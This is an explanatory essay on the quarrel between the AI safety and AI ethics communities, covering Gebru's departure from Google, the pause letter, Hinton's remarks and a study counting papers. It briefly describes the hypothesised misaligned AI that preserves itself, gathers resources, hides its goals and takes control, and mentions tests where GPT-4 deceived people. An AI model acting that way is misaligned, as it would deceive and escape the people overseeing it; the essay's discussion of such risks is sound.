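# AI safety and AI ethics: does dismissing present harms damage the safety movement, and how should the two communities relate?

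## The two communities and how they came to disagree

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Researchers in AI safety work mainly on the possibility that very capable systems will fail catastrophically, help somebody cause a catastrophe, or escape human control. Researchers in AI ethics work mainly on the bias, injustice, surveillance, bad working conditions and lack of accountability that come with systems already in use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were synonyms until 2022, the year he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. He told an audience in Texas that he then learned the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, repeats the remark and calls it exaggerated, though truer than one might wish.

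The two communities have been quarrelling for about ten years. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of belittling the harms AI systems already cause, while drawing money and attention to a disaster that may never come. Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss a danger to everyone without refuting the arguments that it is real. The dispute raises the practical questions of whether safety researchers damage their own cause when they dismiss present harms, and what relationship between the communities would serve both.

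### What each community studies, and who pays

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s, in universities and inside AI companies. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces much of the field's early momentum to findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools that help courts decide prison sentences. Its researchers also study privacy, deepfakes, intellectual property and the energy that models consume. They publish at academic conferences, especially the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and through institutes such as AI Now. Universities employ many of them, and technology companies did too, especially in the early years. Kate Crawford was at Microsoft when she wrote the article that brought the quarrel to newspaper readers, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell worked at Google. Some of the field's best-known researchers therefore criticised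 their own employers' products, which turned out to put them in a weak position.

AI safety has its roots in a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians, whose members wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both belonged to it. Yudkowsky later came to fear what a superhuman machine would do, and the readers of his blog became the community of LessWrong, a web forum where people took the prospect of such machines seriously long before most academics did. Safety researchers still publish a lot on forums, along with preprints, conference papers and company reports. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue.

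Häggström argues for alarm in two steps. First, people can build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take control of the world, and may do so before long. Second, unless the builders take great care, such a machine may have goals very different from ours. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to take control. Researchers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

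Much of the money for this work comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It adopted risks from advanced AI as a focus in 2016 and has moved more than $530 million to the cause, according to Justen, whose employer it funds. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic. AI companies also employ safety researchers.

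Open Philanthropy grew up within effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with the resources they have. Effective altruists started with extreme poverty, which remains one of their main causes. By 2019 their leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing problem, partly under the influence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if all human lives count equally, then future lives count too, and since there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today, an event that prevented them all would be worse than almost anything else. But someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years can fear it for the sake of people alive today, including herself, without relying on this argument.

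### From Crawford's article to the extinction statement

Computer scientists had disagreed about superhuman machines since the early days of their field. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. When the early predictions failed, most researchers retreated to narrow, practical systems, and some came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a series of celebrity warnings revived the debate, just as deep learning was putting AI into ordinary products.

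Crawford turned an argument about engineering into one about justice in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and that this hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She argued that companies were building sexism and racism into the software that sorts people at work, at home and in court. Crawford and Calo (2016) made the same complaint in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* that October. Both articles are early statements of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

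Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called one side futurists, who think attention should go to the radically transformative AI of the long term, and the other presentists, who think it should go to AI that exists or soon will. He hoped to reconcile them around a shared concern for AI's effects on society. Many presentists, unlike Crawford, were engineers who wanted problems they could test. One was Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng and Crawford both opposed the focus on long-term AI, but Ng's objection was that there was nothing yet to work on, while Crawford's was that the wrong people's suffering was getting the attention. Baum also found it ironic that the belief that all lives matter equally leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others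 to set it aside for the sake of people not yet born.

The next turn, which was unrelated to extinction, came at the end of 2020, when Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team. She was known for a 2018 study in which facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time while making almost no mistakes with white men. She and colleagues inside and outside Google had submitted a paper criticizing large language models, which Google already used in its search engine and which now underlie chatbots. Google asked her to withdraw the paper.

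Gebru and Google gave different accounts of what happened next, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both. Gebru told colleagues that she had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers and had warned the public relations and policy staff before she wrote it. She said a senior manager then ordered her to retract it within days, at a meeting added to her calendar a few hours beforehand. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the team had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked for the names of everyone Dean had consulted and their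 exact comments, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Dean called this a resignation and accepted it. Gebru says Google fired her, with immediate effect, over an email in which she told colleagues that the company had "zero accountability" on diversity. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that by the morning of 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her.

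On either account, a company told its own ethics researchers to withdraw criticism of a technology it was using, and one of their leaders was gone within weeks. The affair fed the later quarrel, although nobody involved was arguing about existential risk. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a lasting grievance among ethics researchers that some of them suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in the concerns of AI safety, or at least say they care about them.

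In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published at FAccT in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had grown too big. They cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person, and pointed out that the people climate change harms first are rarely the ones English-language models serve. They also argued that text gathered from the internet overrepresents dominant and often bigoted views, and that developers who collect so much of it cannot document what they have.

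They also denied that language models understand anything. A model strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning, and so trust text that nobody is accountable for. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned the "good morning" in his post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

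The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" affected relations with AI safety more than the concern about carbon emissions did. Anyone who accepts the description has little reason to fear that a larger model will outwit humanity, and some reason to regard that fear as free advertising for AI companies. Safety researchers saw the growth of the same models as a warning. The description was written about the systems of 2021, and models have become far more capable since, but people still argue that talk of dangerous machine minds makes the machines and their makers look more impressive.

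Those two readings clashed in late March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace it. They cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other research, to show that AI poses profound risks.

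Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the talk of powerful digital minds to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. The letter, they wrote, addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products, and a say for the people whom AI systems already hurt, including gig workers, artists and immigrants facing automated border controls.

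"None" was too strong, because the signatories of the pause letter had asked about propaganda and automated jobs, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and called for liability for harm that AI causes. But they described nearly all of these harms as still to come, and they mentioned neither the workers who filter models' outputs nor the artists whose work companies had taken. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's funding added to the suspicion, since Musk had signed the letter and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

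Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter. Two months after the letter, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides the most prominent.

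In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with. The one-sentence statement itself covered only extinction. It also committed its signatories to nothing, whereas the pause letter would have delayed the laboratories by half a year, which probably helps explain why the men running them could sign the statement. Critics who already believed that talk of extinction suited the industry saw the list of names as confirmation.

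### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Throughout these years people on both sides called present harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used these words to mean several things at once. One widely read career guide, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree.

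One distinction is capability, or whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Research on predictive policing concerns systems that police already use, while research on how human-level AI would affect international security concerns systems that were still hypothetical in 2020. Impact is a separate distinction, because a present-day system can have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make inequality irreversible. That question is near-term by capability and long-term by impact, so a researcher who classes all work as simply near-term or long-term is liable to miss it. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work roughly in this area and thought few others were working on it.

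The remaining two dimensions, certainty and extremity, concern a researcher's reasons for choosing a subject more than they concern time. Certainty is how well a problem is already understood. Ng appealed to it with his joke about Mars, since nobody can work productively on a planet where nobody has set foot. Extremity is the scale of the harm. Open Philanthropy appealed to it when it explained its interest in AI by saying that it preferred developments that would affect more people more deeply. The two considerations conflict because the largest imaginable harms tend to be the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the divide.

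The best example of the confusion in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* is an exchange from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. The talk of dates had hidden the real disagreement, which was over how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The paper found a sympathetic audience on the ethics side. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called the divide artificial and lamented that it kept each group from spotting relevant work by the other.

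The four dimensions are useful for sorting research projects, but they don't explain the anger as well because they leave out trust and the question of who holds power over the technology. Bristow and colleagues come closer to explaining it when they point out that the labels are insulting. "Near-term" suggests that people who care about bias are short-sighted, though bias will be around for the foreseeable future, while "long-term" lets the people who use it congratulate themselves on their foresight. The names of the fields have similar problems. Longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is no danger to the people it misjudges. The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted. Reporters in ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recalled that it used to mean practical things, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.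 By 2024 its meaning depended on who was speaking, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024).

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a false binary. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people agree with parts of each. Researchers in both think that companies do not take responsibility seriously, that competition makes matters worse, and that governments need to regulate. Where the camps differ, it is often over how likely AI is to escape control. Safety researchers expect that it eventually could, while ethics researchers put the chance close to nil for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to give more weight to the number of people affected, including future people, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Bristow and colleagues worry that dividing everyone into two camps makes these differences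 harder to discuss, because it leaves fewer people who hold a mixture of views and can explain each side to the other. They map published opinion carefully, but this cannot show how many researchers hold such mixed views.

### What they disagree about now

Changing forecasts have since done more than any argument to make the labels obsolete. In 2020 the most ambitious study of the question, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. Häggström observed that by mid-2024 estimates were often in single-digit years, and were shorter nearer San Francisco. He proposed dropping the term "long-term" for an event that many leading experts thought might happen within the decade. Justen, whose guide covers events up to December 2025, describes the two main wings of AI safety as feuding openly, particularly over whether Anthropic is responsible or hypocritical. Yet both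 expect powerful AI within the next decade and think it likely to end badly. In 2016 Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Many safety researchers in 2026 expect powerful AI sooner than that, so their concern meets his test.

The dates no longer separate the two communities very well, but the kind of evidence they use still does. Ethics researchers can usually point to a person whom a system has harmed, like the man whose greeting the police misread. Safety researchers reason from how capable, goal-directed systems can be expected to behave, with support from experiments. As early as 2023 they could cite tests in which GPT-4 had deceived people, though Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, called these cases isolated and relatively harmless. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethicist, dismissed existential risk that year as "a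 fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström complains that critics like her seldom explain which step of the argument fails. He has a point, but someone can ask for evidence before accepting a claim about the end of the world and still be willing to think about it.

The two communities also disagree about how severe the risks are, sometimes while using the same words. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scholar at Stanford, also spoke of "catastrophic risks to society", by which she meant misinformation, workforce disruption, bias and infringements of privacy. If Amodei's figure is even roughly right, it is hard to see how anything on Li's list could outrank extinction, but if the true figure is close to zero, the catastrophes to worry about are the ones she lists.

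The two communities also disagree about power. Gebru and colleagues insist that the people who build AI systems are accountable, not the systems, and that the race towards larger models is a series of choices made for profit. Safety researchers are more inclined to see developers as caught in a competition that none of them can leave on their own. These positions have moved closer. Justen reports that since 2023, mass job loss and the concentration of power in AI companies have become major concerns in AI safety as well. But some safety researchers work for those companies, and the field's largest donor was an early investor in one of them, so an ethics researcher can agree with safety researchers that too few people control AI and still count them among those people.

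## What counts as dismissing present harms, and how often safety researchers do it

When ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of dismissing present harms, they may mean any of four things. Some safety researchers work on something else. Some never mention bias, surveillance or bad working conditions. Some mention these harms but rank them below extinction risk. Some belittle them, by calling the problems trivial or the people who study them foolish or insincere. Strictly speaking, only belittling is dismissal. The other three can still annoy people, sometimes with good reason, but evidence that safety researchers do one of these things is not evidence that they do another.

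Of the things that might count as dismissing present harms, working on something else is the least objectionable. Researchers specialise, and people don't read a paper on fairness in lending as contempt for those who worry about rogue AI. Critics can reasonably object to how funders and reporters divide their money and attention between the fields, but that objection depends on whether the distraction hypothesis is true, which a researcher's choice of subject can't prove or disprove.

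Silence is harder to judge, because its meaning depends on what the person was supposed to be discussing. A paper on noisy data can leave out labour conditions without dismissing them. The omission means more in a public statement about what the world should worry about, because readers take such a statement as a list of priorities. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 left out present harms, though it contained nothing against AI ethics. Silence can also come from ignorance, which is unflattering but isn't contempt. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, reported in Vox that people in the alignment camp often don't know what problems the ethics researchers are working on.

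Anyone who accepts the case for alarm about AI has to rank other problems below AI risk, but safety researchers differ in how far below. In *Scott Aaronson on "Reform AI Alignment"*, Aaronson describes an "Orthodox" school whose members expect a few elite engineers to save or destroy humanity within a decade or two, and who rank climate change and the future of American democracy far below AI risk. He thinks a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies belong to a more moderate "Reform" branch.

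Outsiders tend to hear any ranking of problems as a put-down. The essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes a prominent figure in AI safety as making "dismissive noises about climate change" because he thought it paled beside risks such as those from AI. By that account, he was ranking two problems, and his tone may or may not have been rude. Ranking harms by size also doesn't settle what to do next, because a smaller harm that is certain and fixable can deserve the next dollar more than a larger one that nobody knows how to prevent.

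Belittling is dismissal with contempt. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of writing off ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", or their problems as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Häggström cites a tweet that Yudkowsky posted in December 2020, the month Gebru left Google. It opens by asking whether somebody in "AI ethics" is "Terribly Concerned" about something, and Yudkowsky shows his contempt through the capital letters and his own quotation marks around "AI ethics".

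People on the ethics side can be dismissive too, as Whittaker was with her "ghost story". Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, argued in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that people who fear doom are generally wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality. As a result, she said, they imagine that the world's biggest problems are things like AI setting off a nuclear weapon. Their background may explain why they are worried, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right.

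### What Hinton said about Gebru

The case critics cite most is a short answer Hinton gave on television. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google after a decade to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The next day he told Jake Tapper of CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Korn reported for the network. Tapper pointed out that other people had done so before him. He said Google had forced out Gebru for voicing concerns, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers more.

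*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a LessWrong post, includes a transcript of the whole reply. Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had mistaken Gebru for a man. He then said that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues were "rather different" from his, that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. One reader suspected from the post's layout that part of the transcript was missing, but checked the recording and confirmed that it was complete.

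Taken by itself, Hinton's remark ranks threats by whether they endanger humanity's existence, and in that narrow sense of "existential" he was plainly right. Many listeners heard the ordinary sense, in which something is existential if a person's life depends on it. Rolling Stone India replied that the harm AI does by making racism and sexism worse "is an existential concern". That is a fair use of the word for a man whom the police arrest because of a false facial recognition match.

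But Tapper had asked about standing up for colleagues, not about which danger was greater, and Hinton's ranking sounded like a reason for not having done so. His critics mostly objected to that. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) she was upset that he had not spoken out during his years in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called his interviews a "redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. She also called his comparison "stunning", because the people who feel AI's present harms most are those society has long marginalized. A columnist in West Hawaii Today (2023) added that a real whistleblower would tell the public what was happening inside Google, as Gebru had.

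That August, Hinton gave Rolling Stone India a different account of his silence. He said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That explanation doesn't depend on how serious her concerns were. It would have been a better answer to Tapper than the one he gave, though it still wouldn't have satisfied Mitchell.

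Hinton also said he still thought it a more serious threat to humanity that machines might replace people as the leading intelligence, but that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The magazine's reporter summed this up as Hinton being more worried about his hypothetical than about present reality, omitting his call for urgent action. Häggström found that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, quoting the statement in a 2024 paper, had cut its last fourteen words, the part about bias and discrimination. He calls the cut malicious. Outsiders can't know the motive, but the cut removed Hinton's call to confront present harms and left only his ranking of the threats.

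So Hinton did not belittle the study of present harms, and when a reporter asked him directly, he called for urgent work on them. But he failed to support a colleague and then gave a poor excuse on television. People who remembered 2020 understandably heard the excuse as contempt, and far fewer of them will have seen the correction in a magazine three months later.

### Clark's admission and the charge of public relations

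The best evidence that some people in AI safety minimise present harms comes from an insider, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI. In one of a series of "spicy takes" about AI policy posted on Twitter in August 2022, Clark (2022) wrote that it was very hard to bring the AI world together because some people who work on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI. He called this very alienating.

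Clark had sat in many such meetings and had no obvious reason to make his own side look worse than it was. His words show that the behaviour existed and drove people away, but not how common it was. He wrote of "some people", meaning people in policy more than researchers, and he was writing in a thread of spicy takes, a format that encourages exaggeration. His verbs "ignoring" and "not considering" describe silence, and only "minimize" suggests that anyone belittled present harms.

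Elsewhere in the thread Clark sounded much like an ethics researcher. He wrote that about 95% of the immediate problems of AI policy come down to who has power under capitalism, and that most talk of democratising AI is public relations that ignores this. One reason bias gets so much more discussion than long-term risk, he wrote, is that people can measure and audit bias, whereas nobody has a clue what to do about many of the long-term problems. He also complained of hostility from the other direction, writing that anyone who raised the odder problems of alignment in a public forum was signing up to be "pelted with rotten vegetables, or called a bigot". People who expect that reception may well stay away from such meetings, and those who attend may then take their absence for indifference.

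Clark's later writing puts more weight on listening. In October 2025 he urged people in his position to spend less time persuading others of their own view of what might go wrong, such as self-improving AI or bioweapons, and more time hearing what worries labour groups, social groups and religious leaders.

Safety researchers have also made a harsher charge. Piper reported that many people in alignment regard much of the ethics work at leading AI companies as "basically just glorified public relations". They think the companies want to be able to say they care about ethics and to avoid embarrassing incidents, and that the work does nothing to change the overall direction of AI development.

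This sounds like belittling, and it can be, but ethics researchers have also doubted that companies are sincere about ethics. When Google announced that it would double its ethics staff, Whittaker called it "a very desperate kind of cover-your-ass move" in AI Now Institute's *What on earth are they doing*. Piper also noted that in surveys, most AI ethics experts did not expect leading companies to change their practices to put moral and social concerns first.

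Whether the complaint is dismissive depends on the conclusion the critic draws. Whittaker's complaint implies that Google should take the harms seriously. A safety researcher who makes the same complaint and concludes that bias is a public relations problem has belittled the concern and the people who work on it in good faith. Gebru's case counts against that conclusion. Google's order to withdraw her paper suggests that the company would tolerate ethics research only within limits. But companies do not usually order their publicists to retract their work, so the order also suggests that her research was not public relations.

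Häggström found little sign of such contempt when he went looking. He had expected each side to be telling the other to step back, but such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, and he found little from the safety side beyond Yudkowsky's tweet and Hinton's comparison. He writes that the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, only about ethicists' insistence that talk of AI safety is harmful and should stop. Häggström is on the safety side himself, so his colleagues' tone may bother him less than it would an ethicist. He was also looking for calls to step back, and a researcher can belittle a field without making one.

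### Counting the papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how the two fields treat each other in 3,555 research papers that had appeared by July 2025. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at the field's two largest conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which both began that year. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

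A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it names or cites it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions or the tension are a major topic, and 4 if they are the central topic. Studying a subject associated with the other field does not count as engagement, so a safety paper that tests a model for bias without discussing AI ethics as a field scores 1.

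The integration score measures how far a paper joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent to discredit, 2 if it uses topics or techniques from both fields without really connecting them, 3 if it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint definition, method or policy proposal. The scales have four steps so that there is no middle value, which an uncertain model may choose by default.

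Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes of engagement. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain. The counts follow from the totals and percentages they report.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | about 1,690 (96.0%) | about 1,680 (94.8%) |
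| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Compartmentalised coexistence means presenting both fields' concerns side by side while avoiding the arguments between them. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, means working on shared problems while stating where the sides disagree. Only 163 papers fall into these three modes, and the other 95.4% are disengaged.

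The word "disengagement" makes that figure sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but two low scores cannot show that anyone refused to engage. One of the safety papers they studied is about robots that have to handle objects without pressing dangerously hard on their surroundings. It had no more reason to discuss AI ethics than a paper on a fairness metric has to discuss superintelligence. Most of the 95.4% is probably just people working on something else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that disengagement has uses, such as keeping researchers on concrete problems and protecting their funding from political polarisation. The drawback is that it leaves stereotypes unchallenged, such as the belief that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist.

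Safety researchers leave AI ethics out of their papers less often than their reputation would suggest. About 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics, while 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Roughly 700 safety papers and 440 ethics papers do mention the other field. Most of these mentions are shallow, since 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers refer to the other field but still count as disengaged.

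References to AI ethics are also a poor measure of concern about present harms. A safety researcher can write about privacy or discrimination without citing anyone from FAccT, or cite a FAccT paper and give it no further thought. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their priorities. In the three rarer modes, 42% to 50% of papers raised discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% worked on fairness methods, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, but they were in the same direction in all three modes.

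The two fields differ most in how often their papers confront the other field. An ethics paper was more than four times as likely as a safety paper to do so. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers confronted it, compared with 0.9% of safety papers, about a sixfold difference. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. If safety researchers are contemptuous of AI ethics, they seldom argue for that view in their papers.

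The counts of 26 and 6 can include calm, well-argued rebuttals, since these also score high on engagement and low on integration. One of the confrontational ethics papers, from 2022, argues that fears of losing control of AI presume that the systems work, when deployed systems often don't. Safety researchers can answer this substantive objection by pointing to what newer systems can do. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, coded what the 163 papers in the rarer modes say about particular risks and remedies. It found them contesting a risk or remedy in only about 17 of 1,254 instances (1.36%). No human independently checked that coding.

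The method can undercount belittling as well as overcount it. A snide sentence in an introduction that names the other field without discussing its positions gets an engagement score of 2, so the paper is counted as disengaged. About 600 safety papers mention AI ethics this briefly, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not record how many of them belittle it.

They did check the model's scores against their own on the 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the rarer modes and on 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.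 Because the rise came from people revising their scores towards the model's, the lower figures are a better guide to how well an independent reader would agree with it.

Classification errors by the model would barely change the 95.4% figure, but they could greatly change the small counts. If the model misclassified one in a hundred of the disengaged papers, that would be about 34 papers. Correcting them would lower the disengaged share by at most a percentage point, but 34 is more than all the confrontational papers in both fields combined. Confrontation would still be rare with errors of that size, though the exact figure of six safety papers might be wrong.

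The fourfold gap may also be partly due to differences in what the two fields publish. Ethics conferences publish a good deal of social criticism, while the safety collection includes papers from Google Research, Meta and a robotics laboratory, many of them pure engineering. Researchers writing about mislabelled data have no occasion to attack anyone. But the gap is wider among papers that mention the other field, a restriction that should exclude much of the engineering.

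The bigger problem is that people are politer in papers than elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what people write on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. Yudkowsky and Clark made their remarks on Twitter and Hinton made his on CNN, so a count of papers would miss all three. Hinton's one answer probably reached more people than all six confrontational safety papers.

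## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Ethics researchers dislike remarks like Hinton's partly because they hear contempt in them. They also fear that when a famous scientist warns on television that machines may take over, viewers and politicians will care less about the people AI systems already harm. Whether this distraction hypothesis is true does not depend on how polite safety researchers are.

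People and institutions can attend to only so much, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and they take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The usual argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms starts from this, but limited attention doesn't tell us what a new worry displaces. Someone who starts to fear an AI takeover might think less about biased algorithms, or less about asteroids, or might begin to worry about AI in general. The hypothesis holds only if extinction and present harms compete for the same scarce resource. Critics have suggested that they compete for public concern, for money and researchers, and for room on the policy agenda. Many add that AI companies stir up the competition deliberately, to escape liability. Any of these claims could be true while the rest are false.

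Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews, because hardly anyone had set it out in an academic paper. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.
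2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but their questions are the right ones. Their reconstruction of the argument is narrower than the complaint people make, since all four effects concern companies and governments. Effects on public opinion and research grants need separate tests.

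Calling something a distraction also implies that it matters less than whatever it draws attention from. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues rely on, concluded for this reason that the debate about distraction was not very important. If the two sides agreed on how likely and how large the various harms were, they would have little to disagree about, and while they don't agree, each will see the other's priority as the distraction. He is right that evidence of displacement could never show whether the fear of extinction is justified. But an ethics researcher who loses a grant to a safety project is worse off whoever turns out to be right about extinction, and will probably remember the loss.

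### Public concern

The best test of how extinction warnings affect public opinion is by two political scientists in Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

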